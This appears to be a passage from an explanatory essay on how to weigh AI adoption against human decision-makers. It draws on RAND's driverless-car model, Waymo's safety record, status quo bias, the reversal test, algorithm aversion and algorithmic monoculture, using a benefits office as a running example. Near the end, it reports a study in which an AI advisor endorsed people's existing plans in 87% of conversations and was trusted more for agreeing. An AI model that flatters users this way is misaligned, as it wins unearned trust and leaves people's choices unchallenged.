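Kalra and Groves (2017) describe a model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that estimates how the timing of driverless cars would affect road deaths. They used it to compare allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online version of the model, uses a future without driverless cars as its baseline.

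RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the 500 scenarios in detail.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer than people | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

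Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long term in every scenario. It also saved more lives in the short term in "nearly all conditions", according to the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

Two assumptions account for most of this result. The first is that the cars are safer drivers than people from the first day, so every mile they take over saves lives on average. The second is that they improve faster when more people use them, because their software learns from experience on the road. Given these assumptions, waiting could save more lives only if it made people adopt the cars much faster later on. The model adds an estimate of how many lives would be lost by waiting.

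A rough calculation shows where the 520,000 lives come from. It assumes that 50,000 Americans a year would die on the roads without driverless cars (more than 37,000 died in 2016, and RAND's scenario has deaths rising) and that the cars' share of driving grows in a straight line. Early release then saves about 1.05 million lives by 2070 and waiting saves 540,000, both close to RAND's figures. But only about 70,000 of the 1.05 million are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Most of the benefit of early release comes from having very safe cars in wide use sooner.

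The number of lives lost by waiting therefore depends heavily on the length of the wait. If companies could make the cars 90% safer by 2030 through testing alone, and people then adopted them as quickly as in RAND's waiting scenario, the cars would save about 900,000 lives by 2070. Insisting on very safe cars would then lead to 150,000 additional deaths instead of about half a million.

The same calculation would favour releasing cars that were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, as long as they still became 90% safer by 2035. Starting with those cars instead of RAND's would lose only about 7,500 lives out of more than a million, because few people would own one in the first years. The result depends much more on the promised improvement than on how safe the cars are when they go on sale. A regulator who relies on this argument needs evidence that the improvement will happen.

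Kalra also acknowledged that a crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and thought the right policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes. By RAND's figures, early release would still save more lives on average as long as its chance of ending driverless cars for good was below 47%, assuming waiting carried no such risk. If the backlash only delayed the cars, the case for early release would be stronger.

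RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles and had worked on Google's project. It said neither he nor the companies had influenced the report. The report's assumptions are public, so readers can test them without relying on that assurance.

### What happened instead

Neither scenario came true. The driverless car that RAND modeled was not for sale in 2020, but Waymo opened a taxi service to the public in Phoenix that year, then in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. According to IIHS, Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. With straight-line adoption, RAND's early-release scenario would have driverless cars doing about 12% of American driving by 2026, but Waymo does about 0.3% even in the areas that the insurers studied.

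Safety has improved much faster than in the scenario. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though RAND modelled deaths, for which the evidence is still thin. Waymo achieved this in 271 million driverless miles, about 0.1% of what people drove in those areas during the insurers' study. So at least one company could make its cars much safer than human drivers without first selling millions of mediocre ones. This weakens RAND's assumption that the cars have to be in wide use to improve quickly.

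The case against demanding near-perfection still holds. A regulator who had required 90% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers before allowing any service would still be refusing Waymo today. By Waymo's figures, those drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than its cars did over the same distance.

The backlash that Kalra feared hit one company, Cruise, while Waymo kept operating. After the 2023 accident described earlier, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later stopped funding its taxi business.

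### A reform three years away

The benefits office faces a smaller version of RAND's question. Suppose the second-reader reform now needs three years, because the office has to find the money as well as the staff. If the office waits for the reform without using the AI, its officials will make 400 more errors a year than the AI would, or 1,200 more in total.

Adopting the AI might also prevent the reform entirely. The office would then make 600 errors a year instead of 500, and the extra 100 a year would cancel the gain of 1,200 after 12 further years, or 15 years from now.

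| Total errors after | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then add second readers | 4,000 | 6,500 | 9,000 | 11,500 |
| Adopt the AI and never reform | 3,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| Use the AI until the reform is ready | 2,800 | 5,300 | 7,800 | 10,300 |

The last row is the best at every date, so the office should aim for it. The difficulty is lock-in, where a choice made now removes better options later. The office might dismiss the officials the second readers were meant to support. The remaining staff might forget how to decide a claim without the AI. Ministers might lose interest in paying for the reform once errors fell from 1,000 to 600.

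The chance of lock-in that the office should accept depends on how far ahead it looks. Over 15 years or less, adopting the AI is at least as good as waiting, even if lock-in is certain. Over 20 years, adopting it is better if the chance of lock-in is below 71%, and over 30 years, if the chance is below 44%. These figures assume that the AI never improves. If its error rate fell to 5%, lock-in would not reduce accuracy.

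They also assume that the reform will arrive if the office waits for it. If it never does, the office will keep making 1,000 errors a year. Over 20 years, waiting is better than a permanently locked-in AI only if the reform has at least a 94% chance of happening. The threshold is this high because second readers would be only slightly better than the AI, while the AI is much better than present practice. An opponent who tells the office to wait is therefore confidently predicting that its budget will cover the reform.

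Refusal can cause lock-in too. A law that reserves decisions for officials may stay in force long after the reason for it has gone, especially if the people it harms don't know they are being harmed. The office should ask how it would reverse either choice and who would push for the change.

Some precautions against lock-in are a small burden compared with the errors at stake. The office could sign a contract that ends when the reform is due, set aside money for second readers before it switches the AI on, and have officials keep deciding a random sample of claims. Deciding these claims would preserve the officials' skills and let the office check whether the AI was still doing better than they were.

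### What a trial is worth

Suppose the office is again unsure whether the AI's error rate is 6% or 14%, but the reform is certain to arrive in three years whatever the office does. By then, the AI would prevent 1,200 errors if its rate is 6% and add 1,200 if it is 14%.

The office could sign a three-year contract now, run the AI alongside the officials for three months and adopt it if it proved good, or adopt it now with the right to stop after three months. An audit of 400 randomly chosen claims would find about 24 errors if the system is good and 56 if it is bad, so three months is almost always long enough to tell which it is.

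| Errors prevented over three years | Good system | Bad system | Average if 50% sure it is good | Average if 80% sure | Average if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year contract now | 1,200 | −1,200 | 0 | 720 | 1,080 |
| Parallel trial first | 1,100 | 0 | 550 | 880 | 1,045 |
| Adopt now, with a right to stop | 1,200 | −100 | 550 | 940 | 1,135 |

An office that is 50% sure the system is good gains nothing on average from either signing the contract or refusing the AI, but a trial gains it an average of 550 correct decisions. The trial is valuable because its result can change what the office does. Once the office is more than about 92% sure, the 100 extra errors from a three-month delay outweigh the protection the trial offers, and the office should sign the contract if it can't get a right to stop. Asking for more evidence is reasonable only while the evidence could change the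 decision and is worth the delay.

If the office can stop after three months, it should adopt the AI as soon as it thinks the system is more likely to be good than bad. Unless it is already certain whether the system is good or bad, the office should be willing to pay for the right to stop.

Wiener describes adaptive licensing, in which a regulator allows a new drug or vehicle for a limited group, studies the results, and then extends permission to more people. Waymo's expansion from city to city has followed roughly this pattern. Adaptive licensing also has drawbacks, since somebody has to collect and analyse the data, and companies are slower to invest when the rules may change.

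A trial that the office can reverse may still permanently harm a claimant. The office can repay money it wrongly withheld, but it can't undo an eviction. If some errors are irreversible, the office should start with claims where a mistake is easy to repair, or have officials check the AI's refusals during the trial. Short trials also reveal little about rare disasters. Three months of claims are enough to measure a 6% error rate, but a fault that appears once in 100,000 cases probably wouldn't show up.

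Wiener supports learning from experience, except with risks that could end civilization, where nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Wiener finds the case for taking precautions before any trial strongest for these risks, but still wants analysts to check whether the precautions could cause another catastrophe.

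## Checking one's own judgement: status quo bias and algorithm aversion

Managers can have accurate figures for every option and still weigh them unevenly. One may forgive the officials' mistakes because officials have always made them, and another may overlook the AI's mistakes because the AI is new. Psychologists have studied both habits, along with people's tendency to trust a machine less after seeing it make a mistake.

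### Keeping what is already there

Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, looked for it by giving 486 students a set of decisions to make on paper. In one, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose among four investments. Some students read only that they had a sum to invest. Others read that a large part of the inheritance was already in one of the four investments, and that the taxes and fees for moving it would be insignificant.

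| Investment | Chosen by students who already held it | Chosen by students with new money | Chosen by students who held another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every investment was most popular among the students who already held it. Of the 111 students who already held an investment, 37 kept it. The choices of the students with new money suggest that only about 25 would have picked it if they hadn't already held it. The groups were small, and only the difference for municipal bonds is clearly larger than chance would explain. The whole questionnaire is stronger evidence, because 31 of 54 such comparisons passed a lenient statistical test, when about five would be expected to pass by chance.

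Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarize their results in a rough formula. If a share *n* of people would choose an option on equal terms, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the status quo, and 0.83*n* choose it when another option is the status quo. So an arrangement that only 40% of people would choose on equal terms would win a narrow majority if it were already in place.

Nobody paid the students for choosing well, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in employees' real choices of health plans and pensions. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a later replication with two samples of just over 300 Americans, found the bias in three of the four questions it repeated, including the one about investments.

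The existing arrangement also influences decisions about amounts. In another of the 1988 questions, students played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and its farmers. All saw the same demand figures, but some read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, while others read 200,000 or 300,000. On average, the three groups gave the town 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet respectively. An extra 200,000 in the old allocation raised the new one by 47,000, about a quarter as much. An office deciding what share of its claims to leave to an AI should expect last year's share to influence its decision in a similar way.

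The best-known evidence from outside a classroom comes from *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991), which asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers already had a much more reliable supply than others. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reports that 60.2% of the customers with the more reliable supply chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

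Some of this may be sensible, since a household used to power cuts may have bought a generator, and one that never has them may have come to depend on a freezer full of food. But it's hard to believe that such adjustments explain why each service was about ten times as popular with the households that already had it.

### Losses and omissions

Loss aversion and omission bias often produce the same result as status quo bias, and Bostrom and Ord suggest that both may contribute to it. Loss aversion is the tendency to give more weight to losing something than to failing to gain it. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to a smaller harm caused by action.

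Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students showed loss aversion when they imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an old building and a better one, with the new landlord paying the moving costs. Students whose firm was in the old building would accept a rent increase of about 10% to move to the better one. Students whose firm was already in the better building wanted a rent cut of about 22% to leave it, so they valued the same difference between the buildings more than twice as much.

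Suppose the benefits office's AI would correct all 1,000 of the officials' mistakes and make 600 new ones. A manager who counts each new mistake twice would compare 1,200 with 1,000 and reject the AI, even though 400 fewer claimants would get a wrong decision. The manager might have a good reason to count new mistakes more heavily, but should be able to say what it is.

Whether people see a result as a gain or a loss depends on the baseline. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that Bostrom and Ord describe, a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as letting 400 people die, only 22% chose it. The first wording uses 600 deaths as the baseline, while the second uses zero deaths.

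Waymo's record can be described in the same two ways. Its cars had about 183 injury crashes, which is about 840 fewer than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. A reader who sees only one of these numbers should work out the other before forming a view.

Omission bias and status quo bias usually favour the same option, but not always. If a law will hand the office's claims to the AI in April unless the minister stops it, status quo bias favours the officials, who decide the claims now, while omission bias favours the AI, because the minister can let the change happen by doing nothing. A minister who would sign an order to keep the officials but not one to bring in the AI is attached to the officials, not merely reluctant to act.

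### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, two philosophers, proposed a way to detect status quo bias. They were writing about people who think that it would be bad to make humans more intelligent, even by a safe and affordable method. Their reversal test has four steps:

1. Someone says that increasing a quantity would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would be better.
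3. If they think that would be bad too, ask why the present amount happens to be the best one.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

When a quantity can take many values, a small change in either direction makes things worse at only a few of them. It would be a coincidence if the present value, which perhaps nobody chose, were one of those few.

Suppose the benefits office already leaves 20% of its claims to the AI, and the director thinks 40% would be too much. The test asks whether 10% would be better. If the director says yes, the test finds no bias, since the director wants less AI. If the director says no, the office needs to know why 20% is right. The reason might be that the trial was set at 20% and nobody has reviewed the figure since.

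Sometimes the present share is the best one. Suppose 8,000 of the office's claims are ordinary and 2,000 are unusual. Officials get 10% of each kind wrong, while the AI gets 2.5% wrong among the ordinary claims and 20% among the unusual ones. The office can tell the two kinds apart and gives the AI ordinary claims first.

| Share of claims left to the AI | Wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
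| 20% | 850 |
| 40% | 700 |
| 80% | 400 |
| 90% | 500 |
| 100% | 600 |

A director whose office is at 80% can prove that both more and less would be worse, but a director who says the same at 20% is wrong about more. The table also shows why the test works best for small changes. Going from 20% to 0% and going from 80% to 100% are both mistakes, but that doesn't show that every share in between is equally good. Bostrom and Ord likewise note that the test is less decisive for very large changes.

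In many offices the AI decides nothing, so there is no opposite change of reducing its share of decisions to consider. Such an office can instead test a related quantity, such as how many decisions it makes by fixed rules. Staff who object to leaving more to a formula can ask whether they would like to abolish the formulas they use now and have each official judge how much rent is reasonable. If they wouldn't, they should explain why today's mixture of rules and judgement is right.

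### Good answers to the test

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify staying where they are, for example because changing would be too expensive. They doubt whether the United States should adopt the metric system for this reason, even though few people think its present units are better. The benefits office would make 150 fewer mistakes a year if it raised the AI's share from 20% to 40%. If the disruption caused a one-time increase of 300 mistakes, the change would take two years to prevent as many mistakes as it had caused. If the law on benefits was going to change in one year and make the AI useless, it would be better to stay at 20%.

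Risk is another good answer if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. Suppose the AI might handle some of the extra claims so badly that it adds 900 mistakes in the year instead of removing 150. The office should stay at 20% if the chance of this is more than one in seven. However, uncertainty alone isn't a reason to stay, because the results could also be better than expected. Bostrom and Ord suspect that people find bad surprises easier to imagine than good ones.

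The third answer is that something has already adjusted the quantity to its best value. Evolution has done this for the size of the human heart relative to the body, so a proposal to enlarge everyone's heart would need a strong argument. Institutions can adapt in a similar way. An office that has spent years moving types of claim between officials and the AI, and auditing the results, has good grounds for trusting the share of claims it now gives the AI.

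Bostrom and Ord add that adaptation is weak evidence if conditions have changed, or if the process selected for something other than people's welfare. Both problems are common in offices. A division of work that suited the AI of three years ago may not suit the current one, and some practices survive because they are cheap or produce few complaints, not because they are accurate.

### The double reversal test

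Because people disagree about how much harm the process of changing does, Bostrom and Ord devised a second test. In it, a poison that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Doctors have a safe therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would say everyone should take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before it arrived. If it would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, then the higher level of intelligence must be better than the original one, and there was already a good case for the therapy before any poison arrived.

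The same steps apply to the benefits office. Officials make all the decisions and get 10% of them wrong.

1. A staff shortage threatens to raise the officials' error rate to 14%. The office gives a random half of the claims to the AI, which gets 6% wrong, so the overall rate stays at 10%.
2. The shortage ends and the officials return to 10%. With the AI still deciding half of the claims, the overall rate falls to 8%.
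3. Should the office now switch off the AI to get its old error rate back?

If the answer is no, there is a strong case that the office should have given the AI half the claims even without a shortage. The test separates two meanings of "status quo": the error rate people are used to, and whatever happens if nobody acts. These conflict here, because someone attached to the familiar error rate has to switch off an AI that would stay on if nobody acted.

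The argument is weaker for the office than for the therapy. By the third step, the office has already paid for the software and trained its staff, so keeping the AI could be right even if buying it would not have been. The staff have also watched the AI work throughout the shortage, which makes keeping it less risky than adopting it was. In Bostrom and Ord's story, by contrast, the burdens of adjusting to a more intelligent population mostly come at the end, when intelligence rises, so people who answer the last question have to take them into account.

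In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's original reversal test needs modifying and that they should have been clearer about the burden of proof it imposes. He also argues that they missed a way to meet this burden and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

The test has two further limits when applied to AI. It treats the AI's share as a single quantity, but an office can raise that share to the same percentage by giving the AI more simple claims or by giving it the appeals, and these are different proposals. It also covers only consequences. A claimant who believes that people have a right to a human decision-maker isn't showing status quo bias by saying so, whatever the error rates are.

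### Losing confidence in a machine

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human judge to an algorithm that performs at least as well. The standard demonstration is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used data from applications to predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

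One group first saw how accurate the model's predictions were for 15 students. Another made its own predictions for 15 students and saw how accurate those were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each prediction that came close. The model was more accurate than the people, but those who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. Four more studies gave the same overall result, including one in which the alternative to the model was another person's predictions.

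Watching a model make mistakes is a good reason to expect more of them, but it is an error to apply this reasoning only to the model and not to the person it is being compared with. Dietvorst and colleagues liken this to a driver who excuses their own bad choice of route but stops trusting a satellite navigation system that makes the same one.

Part of the explanation may be that people compare the algorithm with an idealized human. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same three researchers, cites an earlier suggestion that people expect an algorithm to make some errors but believe that a human could be perfect. It also reports that people think humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. Someone who thinks this way can accept that the AI makes fewer mistakes on average and still believe that a person would have avoided each mistake it does make.

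In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that errors even a non-expert could recognize put people off an algorithm more than equally large errors that were harder to spot. People reacted in much the same way when a person made such an error. Part of what looks like prejudice against machines may therefore be a general distrust of anyone or anything that makes obvious mistakes. That is a reasonable way to judge people, since someone who can't do the easy cases usually can't do the hard ones. It is less reliable for judging an AI, which may fail at something a child could do and still outperform experts at the rest of the job.

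### Is it the machine, or the fact that it's new?

Because people make most decisions now, an experiment that finds a preference for people may be measuring a preference for the usual method. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, separated the two preferences. In one study, 594 people read about a college that tested its way of reviewing applications. In the test, either a human admissions officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would go on to drop out. Some participants read that colleges normally used people for this work, and others read that colleges normally used algorithms. In a second study, 605 people read a similar scenario about checking loudspeakers for defects.

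| Usual method | Who made the mistakes | Still recommended for admissions | Still recommended for loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Person | 55% | 48% |
| People | Algorithm | 11% | 6% |
| Algorithms | Person | 18% | 7% |
| Algorithms | Algorithm | 19% | 31% |

When people were the usual method, participants were far more forgiving of a person than of an algorithm that made the same mistakes. When algorithms were the usual method, this preference disappeared in the admissions study and reversed in the loudspeaker study. Averaging over the rows gives a rough measure of each factor's effect. In the admissions study, being human added 22 percentage points and being the usual method added 23. In the loudspeaker study, the figures were 9 and 33.

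Much of algorithm aversion may therefore be status quo bias, and may fade as people get used to algorithms. Some of it will probably remain, since participants in both studies rated an algorithm's mistakes as somewhat more serious than a person's, even when the algorithm was the usual method.

Tariq and colleagues may have overstated the bias, because they described the usual method as essential to the system as well as familiar, and being essential is a real reason not to replace it. Participants also knew the error rate of only one of the two methods, so anyone who recommended the other did so without knowing whether it made fewer errors.

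### A little control

People are much more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its answers slightly. In the first study of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people predicted how 20 school students had scored in a mathematics test. They knew that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule the model for 10 of the 20 students.

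They also made better predictions than people who couldn't adjust the model's predictions, because more of them used the model. Those who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles moved it by less than 5 on average. In a later study in the same paper, people were about as willing to use the model when they could make only small changes as when they could make large ones.

If an office's AI is better than its officials, letting them alter its answers within narrow limits is an easy way to get them to use it. But they are reassured by having control, not by evidence about the AI, so this would probably work just as well for a bad system. The narrow limits also prevent them from correcting the AI's worst mistakes.

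*Interaction Context is Key* combined 32 experiments on ways of reducing algorithm aversion. Changing the setting in which people met the algorithm had an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.23 across all methods. One of the paper's suggestions for future research is to tell people how many others have found an algorithm useful. This information could make an office more willing to use the AI without giving it a better reason to.

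### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and describe the earlier evidence as mixed. For example, people had relied more on friends than on software for recommendations of books, films and jokes, but had given more credit to a computer in logic problems. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines algorithm appreciation as following the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm, and says that subject experts are often more averse to algorithms than other people are.

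These results don't contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, who thought that people might trust an algorithm until they saw it make a mistake. The difference between experts and others is harder to interpret. Experts may know about cases in which the algorithm fails, or they may overrate their own skill. If a benefits office asks its senior officials whether to adopt the AI, it can't tell from their answer how much each reason contributed.

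Several recent reviews have pooled the evidence. They measure preferences in standard deviations, where a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Review | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) | 163 studies, 82,078 people | AI preferred by 0.27 if people thought it more capable and saw no need for personal treatment; otherwise people preferred by 0.50 |
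| *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) | 440 results, 76,142 people | People preferred by 0.21 on average, and by close to zero in the most recent years |
| Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) | 95 articles, 82,751 people | Customers respond less favourably to AI on average |

An average difference of 0.21 is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, then about 56% of the time a randomly chosen person judging a human would be more favourable than one judging an AI. *Not all AI is created equal* also found that the difference shrank in more realistic experiments, and that reactions were more negative in transport and public safety than in business.

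These averages don't measure bias, because they don't show which option was better. Preferring a person to an AI that does the job badly is good judgement. The first review comes closest to explaining when the preference is a mistake. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for detecting skin cancer, because they feel that medical decisions depend on individual circumstances. That is often true of choosing a treatment. But when the task is to decide whether a mole is malignant, those circumstances justify preferring the doctor only if they make the doctor more accurate, and in this example the AI is more accurate.

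People's stated preferences can also differ from their behaviour. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept medical advice from an algorithm than from a person, but agreed with both equally often.

### Why people want driverless cars to be so safe

Surveys suggest that the public would not be satisfied with a driverless car only slightly safer than a human driver. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people how much traffic risk they would accept. Respondents would tolerate driverless cars only if they were four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Half hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

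Waymo reports 5.6 times fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, which would meet the first of these standards if it applied to injuries. The second may be impossible to meet on roads shared with people. Even if Waymo eliminated every injury crash except rear-end collisions, it would be only about 12 times as safe as human drivers, and it can do little when the driver behind fails to brake.

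Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, use three studies with 4,566 participants to trace the demand that self-driving cars be safer than the average driver to two causes. People are averse to algorithms, and most believe they drive better than average, so a car that is only as safe as the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. Both the aversion and the belief proved hard to change.

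People who think they are better than average aren't always mistaken. Suppose that nine drivers each have one crash in twenty years and a tenth driver has eleven. The average is two, so nine of the ten are safer than average. If all ten switch to driverless cars with 30% fewer crashes than average, their expected total falls from 20 to 14. But the whole reduction comes from the tenth driver, whose expected crashes fall from 11 to 1.4, while each of the other nine goes from one to 1.4. It can therefore be reasonable for the nine to refuse to switch, even though their city has good reason to want everyone to do so.

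People's overconfidence shows when they compare themselves with the median driver instead of the average. At most half of all drivers can be safer than the median, so if nine out of ten believe they are, at least four of those nine are wrong. Even a driver who really has half the average rate of injury crashes would have 64% fewer in a car with Waymo's record.

Surveys record people's first reactions, which may change once they know more. For the research behind its planned safety principles, the British government gave participants time to learn about the subject, hear different views and discuss the trade-offs before asking what they thought of the "careful and competent" standard that the law sets for self-driving cars (Department for Transport, *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles*, 2026). This suits the question better than a quick survey, because people who first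 think the standard is too low may judge it differently once they have considered what happens while the cars stay off the road.

### When a stricter standard is reasonable

Holding a machine to a higher standard than a person can be reasonable rather than biased, for example when its safety is uncertain. If the best estimate is that a new driverless car has 20% fewer crashes than human drivers, but the true figure could be anywhere from 45% fewer to 10% more, a regulator may want a larger margin before allowing thousands of them. This reason weakens as the evidence grows. Someone who wanted a fivefold advantage after one million miles because there was little data should accept a smaller one after 270 million.

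Another reason is that a software fault can affect every car at once, for example after a bad update, while a driver's dangerous habit endangers only the people near one car. Two options with the same average number of crashes can therefore differ in their risk of many crashes in one week, and a regulator may fairly ask for a lower average from self-driving cars. It could also ask for updates to go to a few cars first, which addresses the problem more directly.

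It can also be reasonable to hold machines to a higher standard than humans because machines can do more. If a company could halve its self-driving cars' crashes by adding a cheap sensor, requiring the sensor would save lives, even though no such improvement is possible for human drivers. But this works only if the company complies. If it would leave the market instead, people would keep driving themselves and crashing as often as they do now.

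A stricter standard looks more like a bias if its supporters can't say which of these reasons they have in mind, or if they raise the standard each time a machine meets it. A useful check is to swap which option is already in place. Suppose an AI has decided the office's claims for ten years and gets 6% of them wrong, and someone proposes replacing it with officials who would get 10% wrong. A manager who would reject this proposal, but who also refuses to replace today's officials with the AI, has to point to a difference between the two situations, which might be the cost of the change or the AI's lack of a long record. If the only difference the manager can find is that the officials are already there, the preference is status quo bias.

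### Trusting machines too much

People can also make the opposite mistakes. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that someone accused of clinging to the status quo could accuse the other side of favouring whatever is new. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* describes automation bias, which leads people to rely on an algorithm's advice more than they should.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how people can come to trust an AI for poor reasons. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a recent version of ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

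People rated the AI's advice as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers', by about 0.9 standard deviations. But the AI endorsed the person's own plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. The more an adviser seemed to agree with people, the less manipulative they thought it was. The advice had no clear effect on donations, which averaged about £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice.

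The human baseline in this experiment was also easy to beat. The advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and they wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. A well-informed friend might have scored much higher. Before having such a conversation, people tend to say they would rather ask a person. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants preferred human advice on nine of ten topics, most strongly on dating, and preferred an AI only on technology.

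Someone worried about their own bias might ask an AI to check their reasoning, but if they reveal which option they prefer, the AI may simply agree. It may also be biased itself. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), eight language models rated how much they would trust a person and an algorithm with various tasks, and all eight gave higher ratings to the person. The models included Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are now old, so current ones may answer differently.

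A fair test of whether someone favours an AI because it is new is to offer the same improvement from something ordinary. Suppose a training course would cut the officials' error rate to 6%, the same as the AI's, for the same price. A manager who wants the AI but not the course is attracted by something other than accuracy. That may be speed, which is a good reason if the office needs it, or the wish to announce something new.

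The benefits office can guard against both kinds of bias by hiding the labels. Before the audit results arrive, the manager writes down how much better a new arrangement would have to be to justify changing. A colleague then presents the options as A, B and C, with their error rates, delays, running costs and worst mistakes, but without saying which uses an AI or which is in place now. The manager ranks the options before learning which is which. If the manager then wants to change the ranking, they have to write down why, so that somebody else can judge the reason.

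## When a lower error rate does not settle the matter

A manager who ranks the options without knowing which one uses an AI assumes that using an AI doesn't matter in itself. Many people think it does. They worry that an AI would repeat one mistake everywhere, harm the wrong people or answer to nobody, and some think a machine should never make certain decisions. Any of these objections could be sound even if the AI makes fewer mistakes on average.

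### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose a country has 100 benefits offices, each deciding 10,000 claims a year. An AI normally gets 5% of claims wrong, but each year there is a one-in-twenty chance that a faulty update raises its error rate to 25% for that year. Its long-run average is 6%. The government can give every office the same AI, or let each office buy one from a different supplier, with the same accuracy and risk of a fault.

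| Wrong decisions a year, nationwide | One shared AI | A separate AI in each office |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Typical year | 50,000 | About 60,000 |
| Worst year in twenty | 250,000 | About 68,000 |

With separate AI systems, about five offices have a fault in a typical year, while with a shared system either every office does or none does. The shared system does better than the separate ones in nineteen years out of twenty, so a trial lasting a year or two would probably favour it.

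250,000 mistakes in one year can do more harm than the same number spread over several. If appeal tribunals can correct 70,000 decisions a year, the shared AI would leave 180,000 people waiting after a bad year. Mistakes from separate systems would exceed the tribunals' capacity only about once in ninety years.

The best reply is that a shared fault is easier to find and fix. One audit of 400 claims would reveal it nationwide, while separate systems would need a hundred such audits. If the government fixed the fault after three months, a bad year would have 100,000 mistakes instead of 250,000, and the long-run average would fall to 52,500.

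People make correlated mistakes too. Officials across a country follow the same manual, and a hurried change in the law can lead all of them to stop the wrong payments. The AI's worst year should therefore be compared with the officials' worst year, not with an imagined system in which offices never make the same mistake at once.

### Algorithmic monoculture

"Algorithmic monoculture" is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a single crop, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms based on that analogy.

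Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall without any sudden fault, even if it is more accurate than what each user would otherwise rely on. In an invented example of how this can happen, two firms, Acme and Bolt, each hire one of three candidates, two good and one poor. Acme chooses first. An algorithm ranks the poor candidate last 90% of the time and in the middle 10% of the time. The firms' own recruiters are less accurate, and rank the poor candidate last 88% of the time, in the middle 10% and first 2%.

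| Who ranks the candidates | Good hires in 1,000 rounds, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Each firm's own recruiter | 1,911 |
| One shared algorithm | 1,900 |
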